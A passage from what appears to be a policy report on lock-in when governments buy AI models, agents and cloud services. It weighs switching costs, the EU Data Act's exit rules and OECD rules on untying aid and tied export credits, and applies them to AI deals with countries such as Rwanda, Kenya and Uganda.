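The ministry then has to check that the new model does the job, because models respond differently to the same prompt (the written instructions for a task). A benefits office with 40 prompts would need 80 working days to revise and test them at two days each. But it would have to do much of this work even if it kept its supplier, because AI companies regularly retire old models and customers have to test the replacements. The office could include a rival's model in those tests with little extra work.

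Fine-tuning, or further training a model on the customer's own examples, makes it harder to change suppliers. Companies that offer it as a service generally don't let customers take the resulting model elsewhere. A ministry that keeps its examples can repeat the training with another supplier, but it must pay again. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model, it can keep the finished model as a file.

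AI agents will probably be harder to replace than any of these. An agent that handles permit applications needs connections to the ministry's records, permission to change them and rules for when to ask a person. If the ministry built all this with one vendor's tools, it would have to rebuild much of it to switch vendors.

Shared standards can reduce the work of changing suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common method for connecting AI systems to data and tools, and A2A lets agents from different makers communicate. The CMA reports that AWS and Microsoft have added support for both standards across a range of cloud products. If a ministry connects its land registry through MCP, another company's agent can use the same connection, but staff still have to set the agent's permissions and test it.

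AI may also make it cheaper to leave a cloud. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching, at least to some degree. If agents could do half of the 65 months of work in the ministry example, the cost would fall from $390,000 to about $195,000, plus the cost of the agents. So far, cloud companies have mostly aimed their migration agents at incoming customers. Microsoft's agent, for example, mainly moves systems from a customer's own machines to Azure. The CMA expects such tools to help customers switch between clouds in future too.

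Price data also suggest that lock-in to models has been weak. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Most developers publish one list price for old and new customers, so they can't easily charge locked-in customers more. A ministry that always wants the newest model won't see savings on this scale, because the drop applies to a fixed level of ability.

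Customers also change AI models more often than cloud providers. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 11% of teams building with AI had switched model vendors in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor. The 11% is more than ten times the CMA's rate for clouds, although the two groups of customers differ and Menlo invests in Anthropic. Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 technology executives the same year and found that 37% used five or more models. Some said switching was becoming harder as they built agents around particular models, so rates from 2025 may overstate how freely customers move now.

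Open-weight models limit what a vendor can charge even if the customer never uses them. The best ones are some months behind the strongest proprietary models, but many government tasks, such as sorting letters or summarising forms, don't need the latest capabilities. If a ministry can show that an open-weight model does the work for $200,000 a year, its current vendor can charge at most that plus the cost of switching.

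### Government buyers

Governments have had trouble changing computer suppliers since long before cloud computing. The economist Shane Greenstein (1993) studied US federal agencies' purchases of mainframes, the large central computers of the 1970s and early 1980s, and found that agencies tended to buy from the company that had supplied their existing machines. This held even after he accounted for how well each seller suited the agency and whether the new system was compatible with the old one. Something else, perhaps staff familiarity with the supplier, seems to have favoured the incumbent.

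Officials can also exclude rival suppliers through the wording of a tender. The European Commission's *Against lock-in* (2013) encouraged public bodies to specify open standards, such as published file formats, instead of particular products. It projected that this could save them more than €1.1 billion a year, mainly by attracting more bidders. The same reasoning applies to AI. If a ministry asks for Copilot licences instead of "an assistant that can read and edit the ministry's documents", only Microsoft's resellers can bid.

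British policy requires competitive tendering for public cloud contracts, yet AWS and Microsoft appear to be the largest suppliers to the public sector, the CMA found. They hold a similar position in the wider market, so this alone doesn't show that officials favour them. Smaller cloud companies have complained that officials did not tender some contracts fairly, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Where lock-in is strong

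The CMA's evidence supports the ratings below for cloud services and Microsoft's software. The ratings for fine-tuned models and agents are inferences from how the products work, because nobody has published switching costs for them.

| What the customer would replace | Main cost | Lock-in | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage | Egress fees | Weak for most customers | Free switching |
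| Cloud databases and access controls | Rewriting programs, retraining staff | Strong | Kubernetes, coding agents |
| Microsoft business software | Finding a substitute, or paying more to use it on another cloud | Strong | Possible CMA rules after February 2027 |
| Chips, for those who train models | Rewriting chip software | Strong | Software that supports several makers |
| A model on a company's servers | Testing, revising prompts | Weak | Similar request formats, open-weight models |
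| A fine-tuned model | Repeating the training | Moderate | Keeping the examples |
| Agents | Rebuilding connections, permissions and tests | Moderate, probably growing | MCP and A2A |

An assistance package can combine a service that is easy to replace with one that isn't. Suppose a provider gives a ministry free use of an AI model but requires it to keep its records in the provider's cloud database. The ministry could replace the model in a few weeks, but moving the database might take a year. The ministry would be safer accepting the model and keeping its records in a system it can move.

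### Europe's right to leave

The European Union's Data Act is meant to reduce lock-in by limiting what providers can charge customers for leaving, but it does not set the price of the service. It came into force on January 11, 2024, and most of its rules have applied since September 12, 2025. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, providers may currently charge a departing customer only the direct cost of the switch, and from January 12, 2027 they may not charge for switching at all. Customers who use two providers at once may still have to pay for data transfers, but only at cost.

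The Act also bars providers from requiring more than two months' notice. They must normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Companies that rent out basic infrastructure must help the customer get comparable results from the new provider. Those that sell other cloud services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format.

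In the two-period model, the current supplier can overcharge a customer by up to the cost of moving. The ministry with 30 applications would pay $390,000 for engineers and perhaps $200,000 in egress fees, so its provider could overcharge it by up to $590,000. Abolishing the fees lowers that limit by about a third. The rules on interfaces and formats could lower it further by reducing the engineering work, depending on how closely providers follow them.

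The Act doesn't ban penalties for ending a contract early. If a ministry has promised to spend $3 million and leaves after spending $2 million, the provider may still demand some or all of the remaining $1 million.

The Act protects customers in the EU, so it covers a Maltese ministry but not a Kenyan or Rwandan one. Google, AWS and Microsoft each introduced free switching worldwide in early 2024, which gives customers elsewhere some of the same benefit, but with more conditions. Microsoft's original terms required a customer to cancel all its Azure subscriptions before it could claim its fees back, and AWS reserved the right to change its terms at any time. Other companies have limited the benefit to Europe. IBM told the CMA that it planned to charge its EU customers at cost for switching, a rate that doesn't apply in Britain.

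A government outside the EU can ask for the same terms in its own contract, including free data transfer on exit, a maximum notice period, help with the move and a named export format. It will have the most leverage before it signs, while the provider is still competing for its business.

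## Whether untying rules could apply to AI partnerships

A ministry that wants good exit terms usually has to negotiate them with the vendor on its own. Recipients of tied aid have had some help, because donor governments have agreed with each other to limit tying. The two main agreements are the DAC's recommendation on untying and a separate arrangement on export credits. Few current AI deals fall under either, but governments could use several of their terms in AI partnerships.

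### The untying recommendation

The DAC adopted its recommendation in 2001 and revised it in 2026. The current OECD text commits donors to untie aid as far as possible, in law and in practice, to four groups of countries: the least developed countries on the United Nations' list, the heavily indebted poor countries that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) identifies, other low-income countries, and countries that can borrow from the World Bank only through IDA. Many lower-middle-income countries belong to none of these groups.

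The commitment covers investment projects, sector programmes, balance-of-payments support, debt forgiveness, import support, contracts to run utilities, and purchases by non-governmental organisations. It excludes food aid, humanitarian aid and free-standing technical co-operation, meaning training and advice outside an investment project. The last exclusion matters for AI because nearly every package includes training. A donor that buys servers for Ugandan clinics should let firms from almost anywhere bid, but if it trains the nurses in a separate project, it may limit the hiring to trainers from its own country.

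Donors with rules of origin or minimum national content requirements must take the steps needed to keep covered aid untied. A donor that applied a rule like the American export program's 51% hardware test to a covered aid project would therefore break its commitment.

A donor should give notice of an untied offer at least 30 days before bidding opens, and the OECD posts the notice on a public website. Bidding should normally last at least 45 days, or 90 days for projects worth 50 million special drawing rights (SDR) or more (about $70 million). The SDR is the IMF's unit of account. Donors then report each winner's name, address and country of incorporation. Contracts below SDR 700,000 (about $1 million) need no advance notice, and donors report them only as yearly totals.

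Donors may also reserve aid for local suppliers and report it separately as "locally targeted". The basic requirement is that the supplier be incorporated in the recipient country. A Rwandan subsidiary of an American cloud company would qualify unless the donor added an ownership requirement, which the rules allow when the aid is meant to help particular groups.

OECD recommendations are political commitments and are not legally binding. A donor can depart from the one on untying aid in exceptional cases, for development reasons unrelated to trade, as long as it informs the DAC. Japan has reserved the right to tie the aid it gives to any covered country that is not on the least developed list.

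### The limits on tied loans

The other agreement deals mainly with loans. The OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) is the latest version of what its participants call a gentlemen's agreement, in force since 1978. The participants are Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. They want exporters to compete on price and quality, not on whose government offers the cheapest loan.

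In 1991 the participants added limits on tied aid so that donors would not spend it on projects that ordinary loans could finance. OECD's *Aid and export credits* lists three limits. Tied aid may not go to countries with incomes above the lower-middle-income range or pay for projects that should be commercially viable. It must also have a concessionality level of at least 35%, or 50% for a least developed country.

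The income limit and the viability test do not apply to stand-alone tied aid that is at least 80% concessional. They also do not apply to any tied aid to the least developed countries, although that aid must still meet the 50% minimum.

The 35% minimum subsidy discourages donors from using tied aid to win contracts because it makes this more expensive. Without a minimum, a government could secure a $100 million order for its exporters by giving away $10 million in soft loan terms. With the minimum, the same order costs it $35 million, so it needs another reason to support the project.

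The Arrangement also uses its own discount rates, which are based on market interest rates and differ from the DAC's. The ten-year loan of $100 million at 2% described earlier had a grant element of about 35% at the DAC's 7% rate. If the Arrangement's rate were 6%, the loan's concessionality would be only 29%. The loan would count as aid, but a participant could not tie it.

Tied loans remain available within these limits. Austria's export bank, OeKB, offers soft loans for mainly Austrian goods and services, and foreign content can make up no more than half the contract.

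China belongs to neither agreement, so the Chinese loans that paid for Huawei's networks in Uganda and Senegal broke none of these rules. If a lender outside the Arrangement, such as a Chinese bank, offers a government a loan on softer terms than the Arrangement allows, a participant can match those terms after notifying the others.

### How a data centre would fare

A government that wants to give tied aid for a data centre has to show that the project is not commercially viable. It can show either that the project could not cover its running costs and repay its capital at market prices, or that no one is likely to finance it on market or ordinary export-credit terms.

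OECD's *Ex Ante Guidance for Tied Aid* (2005), which draws on more than 131 notified projects, explains how the participants usually decide whether a project qualifies for tied aid. Projects tend to qualify if their main output is a public good, if customers are slow to use expensive capacity, or if users are too poor to pay a market price. A telephone network for poor, remote villages would probably qualify, but a factory that makes something with a market price probably would not. The guidance covers sectors from power to manufacturing but has no category for data centres, so officials would have to reason from these examples.

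Suppose a lower-middle-income country wants a $50 million data centre with 1,000 AI chips. Running it costs $3 million a year, and repaying the capital over ten years at 6% costs about $6.8 million a year. If customers pay $2 per chip-hour, the centre breaks even when they use the chips 56% of the time. With banks, startups and universities as customers, it could be viable, which would rule out tied aid. It would not be viable if its only customers were a few ministries that used the chips 30% of the time.

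The result also depends on how long the chips last. The guidance assumes ten years of repayments for most projects, but under the Arrangement a loan may not run longer than the equipment lasts. If the chips need replacing after five years, the yearly repayment rises to about $11.9 million and the centre must be 85% used to break even. Many more data centres would then qualify.

Konza's data centre in Kenya loses money, which would help an application for tied aid. But the participants would want to know whether ministries pay market prices there, because a government could otherwise make any project eligible by undercharging its own offices. For projects over SDR 50 million, the participants also give special weight to whether ordinary finance is likely to be available.

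A project that fails the test can still receive an ordinary export credit, which is also for buying the lender's exports. The viability rule therefore changes what the country pays for its loan but does not widen its choice of suppliers.

### Four AI deals under the rules

A country's protection depends on its income and on which lists include it. The table shows where each country with AI deals, digital projects or chip restrictions described earlier stands.

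| Country | Status | Covered by the untying recommendation? | Conditions for tied aid under the Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, Uganda, Senegal | Least developed | Yes | At least 50% concessional |
| Ghana | Lower-middle income, heavily indebted | Yes, though Japan may tie | At least 35% concessional, and not commercially viable |
| Kenya | Lower-middle income | No | At least 35% concessional, and not commercially viable |
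| Thailand | Upper-middle income | No | At least 80% concessional |
| Malta, Qatar, Chile | High income | No, and not eligible for ODA | At least 80% concessional |

Rwanda is in the group with the strongest protection, but neither agreement covers the models and credits that Anthropic gives Rwanda's government, because both apply to official money and Anthropic is spending its own. If a donor government paid Anthropic for the same help, the software might count as project aid, which the donor should put out to tender. The training could still be exempt as technical co-operation.

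The US Export-Import Bank has more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity, and the White House wants it to finance full-stack AI packages, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. Suppose Kenya buys a designated package for $50 million with one of the bank's loans. The loan is not aid, so the untying recommendation does not apply. The Arrangement applies only to the financial terms. It requires Kenya to pay at least 15% ($7.5 million) up front and sets a minimum interest rate. Because the Arrangement excludes ordinary export credits from its definition of tied aid, the 35% minimum and the viability test do not apply.

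If Washington added a grant to make the offer more attractive, the grant and the loan would count as one tied aid package. Since the export credit counts as having no concessionality, the grant would have to be at least $17.5 million, and the project would have to pass the viability test. If the United States instead paid American consultants $500,000 to plan the system, the minimum would not apply because the payment would be below the threshold for technical assistance, even though the consultants might write specifications that suit American products.

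Suppose a DAC donor gives Uganda, a least developed country, $20 million for a system that uses AI to read chest X-rays. This is investment project aid to a covered country, so the donor should announce it and give firms from almost anywhere at least 45 days to bid.

The rules still leave several ways to favour one vendor. Officials could write the tender around a particular model, or the donor could put training and support into a separate technical project. The winner's country of incorporation may also be misleading, since a Ugandan reseller could win the contract and pass most of the money to a foreign cloud company. If the ministry pays for the renewal itself, that contract isn't aid, even though lock-in would cost the ministry most at that stage.

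Malta, Qatar and Chile cannot receive ODA, so their agreements with AI companies and Washington count as ordinary purchases or partnerships under the aid rules. Thailand can receive aid, but donors have not promised to untie it. The Arrangement does prevent participants from offering Thailand a slightly subsidised tied loan for a national data centre, but it does not affect the American chip rule of November 2026.

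### How well donors have kept their promise

The OECD reported in 2022 that donors had formally untied 91.5% of the covered aid in 2020, the second-highest share on record, though some persistently fell well short. It scheduled its next report on the subject for 2026.

The tied share is higher across all bilateral aid, including the kinds and countries outside the commitment. Simonds (2026), in *Aid off course*, a report for Eurodad, found that the formally tied share mostly stayed between 16% and 19% from 2010 to 2023. It dropped to 10.8% in 2020, which Simonds attributes to the pandemic, so the OECD's figure for covered aid may also come from a year when unusually little aid was tied. The United States ties the most among the six largest donors. Japan ties a lot of aid but still complies almost entirely with the recommendation, because most of its tied aid falls outside the rules.

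Formally untied aid often goes to the donor's own companies anyway. Eurodad calculated that 52% of the value of untied contracts in 2018 went to suppliers in the donor country, and that for nine donors the share was over 80%, according to Polity. Suppliers in the least developed and heavily indebted countries won only 11%. In the OECD's figures for 2019–20, donor-country suppliers won about half the value of contracts but only a third of the number, so their average contract was about twice as large as those of other suppliers.

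Truly open competition seems unlikely to give firms from nine donor countries more than 80% of the money, but these figures don't prove that donors cheat. The OECD cautions that the awards represent only a small share of some donors' bilateral aid, and domestic firms may make the best bids. The share won by domestic firms would be a less useful test for AI, because American companies would win many fair tenders for models and chips.

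The records also cover only the main contractor. The International Aid Transparency Initiative, or IATI (2025), described a pilot with the OECD that used Australian data and IATI's own data to trace payments to subcontractors. The pilot showed that this is possible, though the quality of the data varied. In an AI project, tracing payments would show whether the local company that won the contract did the work or resold a foreign service.

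Carcelli (2021), in *Reconsidering Bureaucratic Capacity and Treaty Compliance*, offers an explanation for donors' uneven compliance. The tied share of aid to the least developed countries fell from nearly 13% in 2001 to 5% by 2004, but had risen to 16% by 2010. Carcelli traced most of the increase to agencies whose main job is not development, such as agriculture, labour and energy departments. The main aid agencies, whose heads attended the meeting where donors made the commitment, kept their tying low. Countries with a single aid agency also complied better. Carcelli argues that business groups that could no longer get tied contracts from the aid agency turned to departments closer to them.

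The pattern fits this account but does not prove it. An agriculture department may tie more of its aid because it sends its own experts and seeds, not because farmers have lobbied it. The finding is still a warning for AI, because commerce and technology ministries, export banks and companies arrange most of the partnerships, and few of these bodies ever promised to untie anything.

### Less aid to untie

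The money that the recommendation covers is also shrinking. According to OECD (2026), aid from DAC members and associates fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, to $174.3 billion. Third World Network reported that the OECD expected DAC countries' aid to fall another 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion in 2024 prices.

A government that loses a donor's health grant may be more willing to accept a company's free AI model on whatever terms come with it. Donors also have more reason to tie aid when budgets are tight, because they can tell voters that the money supports jobs at home. Simonds cites the EU's infrastructure program, Global Gateway, whose flagship projects often benefit European firms directly, and German politicians who want aid to serve national interests.

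The limits on tied loans may change too. In April 2026 the heads of the G7 countries' export credit agencies discussed how to cooperate on AI and whether they needed to address "underlying issues related to tied aid", according to the *Heads of G7 export credit agencies meeting communique 2026* (2026). They favoured more flexible financing to support competitiveness, but did not say they wanted looser rules on tying.

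### Terms worth borrowing

Governments could adopt the better parts of these agreements without a new treaty by writing them into their procurement laws or AI strategies, or by demanding them in each negotiation.

Of the untying rules, those on publication would be the easiest to apply to AI partnerships. A ministry could announce 30 days before signing that it is considering a partnership, which would give rival companies time to make an offer, and afterwards publish the supplier, value and length of the deal. Eurodad's *Exposing Tied Aid* argues that donors should publish the contracts they award, and publishing AI partnership contracts would be useful too.

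The DAC's 1992 rules, which the OECD reprinted in 2026, also contain a good method for comparing bids that come with loans. They apply to tied loans for projects worth more than SDR 50 million. The recipient should hold an international tender and rank the bids on price and technical quality before considering the financing. A very poor country may still choose the bid with the soft loan if it ranks second or third, or if the price difference is reasonable.

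Suppose a German company bids $80 million for a hospital AI system and an American one bids $88 million for equal quality, with a loan whose soft terms are worth $12 million. The German bid ranks first on price. But the American offer costs the country $76 million after subtracting the value of the loan terms, so a poor country could sensibly take it. The country would also know that the higher price had used up $8 million of that $12 million, which it would not know if it had negotiated only with the American company.

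Bundled AI offers need a separate price for each part. Under the Arrangement, participants treat a grant and a loan as one package if the recipient can get the grant only by accepting the loan, even when the link is informal or the donor splits the contract. A ministry could apply the same reasoning to free software. Suppose a company offers the ministry's staff free AI assistants if the ministry moves its records to the company's cloud for $6 million a year. A rival charges $5 million a year for the cloud and $2 million for three years of similar assistants. Over three years, the ministry would pay $18 million for the bundle or $17 million to buy both services from the rival.

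Neither agreement covers what happens after the contract begins, so a ministry can hold a perfect tender and still be locked in three years later. Untying rules therefore need exit terms like those in the EU's Data Act. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends that countries make their national systems work with multiple platforms and providers. A ministry can also include the cost of leaving when it ranks bids. If it expects to switch, a $10 million bid with a $3 million exit cost is worse than an $11 million bid with a $1 million exit cost.

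### Pooled money and the World Bank fund

Donors can avoid tying by putting money into a common fund and letting recipients decide what to buy. The OECD calls such flexible funding the most effective means of untying. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion global fund to improve developing countries' access to AI, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). If 100 countries shared it equally, each would get $30 million, enough for about 600 chips at the cost per chip in the data centre example. A shared regional centre might therefore be a better use of the money. *From Divide to Delivery*, by the American think tank CSIS, suggests that pooling could cut costs by up to half compared with separate national projects.

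The US Treasury's planned AI fund at the World Bank could be a pooled fund of this kind, but whether its aid is tied will depend more on its rules than on its location. The White House announced the fund in February 2026 as a way to help countries overcome barriers to AI adoption. It listed the fund among its measures to speed up global adoption of American AI, and did not say who may supply the projects or who will decide what to buy. If the fund follows the World Bank's usual open bidding, a ministry could use the money for a Korean data centre or a French model. If it pays only for American technology, its aid will be tied even though the World Bank hosts it.

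The existing agreements would be little help in that case. The Arrangement's limits on tied aid do not apply to multilateral institutions' programmes, and the OECD describes pooled funds as inherently untied. That description would be wrong for a fund with a restricted list of suppliers.

The United States is also pressing the World Bank to change its purchasing in general. In *Statement by Scott Bessent* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary asked for more competition, wider use of quality as well as price in choosing bids, and closer scrutiny of state-owned companies, but he did not mention the AI fund. Judging quality could help a ministry avoid cheap systems that are expensive to run, and checking for state subsidies could make bidding fairer. The same changes could shut out Chinese state companies without any rule on nationality. Recipients should ask for the fund's purchasing rules before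 planning projects around it.

### Security, speed, gifts and rivals

Governments have good reasons to keep some suppliers away from health records or police systems, and they can do so in an open tender. A ministry can require that data stay in the country, that outside experts inspect the software, and that no foreign government can order the supplier to hand over records. It can also exclude a named company and publish its reasons. Security is a weaker justification for rules that favour one country's products over those of its allies. Concern about Chinese access to data, for example, does not justify rejecting a Korean server.

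The recommendation's minimum tender periods add up to 75 days for an ordinary project and 120 days for a large one, before anyone evaluates the bids. That is a long wait for a small pilot, so governments could exempt pilots below about $1 million, just as the recommendation exempts projects of that size from advance notice. The exemption should end with the pilot, because otherwise a ministry could extend a free trial into a national system without inviting other bids. The delay is modest for large projects, which can run years late even without a tender, as Uganda's fibre network did.

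The objection that companies would give less is the most serious, because a ministry may have no other offer. Requiring a tender before accepting free licences would make little sense, since the company cannot give away its rivals' products. Lighter conditions would be better: no exclusivity, a published end date, free export of data, and a tender before the government starts to pay. A company that only wants to show what its model can do loses little by accepting these conditions, and it has no discounted price to keep secret.

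Some companies would still offer less, because they expect to earn back the gift at renewal. A smaller package may not hurt the ministry, however, if exit terms also limit the overcharge. In the earlier worked example, a $100 million package with a tying cost of 25% and a $30 million overcharge at renewal was worth $50 million to the ministry. If exit terms cut the largest possible overcharge to $10 million, the company could shrink the package to $75 million and the ministry would be no worse off (75 ÷ 1.25 − 10 = 50). If the company withdrew the offer, the ministry would lose the $50 million, so it should find out which terms the company will accept before insisting on all of them.

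Untying rules do not bind suppliers whose governments have not agreed to them. If DAC donors untie their aid while China ties its loans, Chinese companies can bid for Western-funded projects and face no foreign competition for Chinese-funded ones. Western governments can respond by matching Chinese terms, which may get a recipient a cheaper loan but will not give it a choice of suppliers.

A recipient's own law reaches further than either agreement because it can cover a gift from Anthropic, a loan from the US Export-Import Bank and a contract with Huawei. Its weak point is its exceptions, as in Uganda, where the ministry said the procurement regulator had approved the untendered Huawei deal. A law on AI purchases should therefore require officials to publish every waiver, with the reason and the name of whoever signed it.
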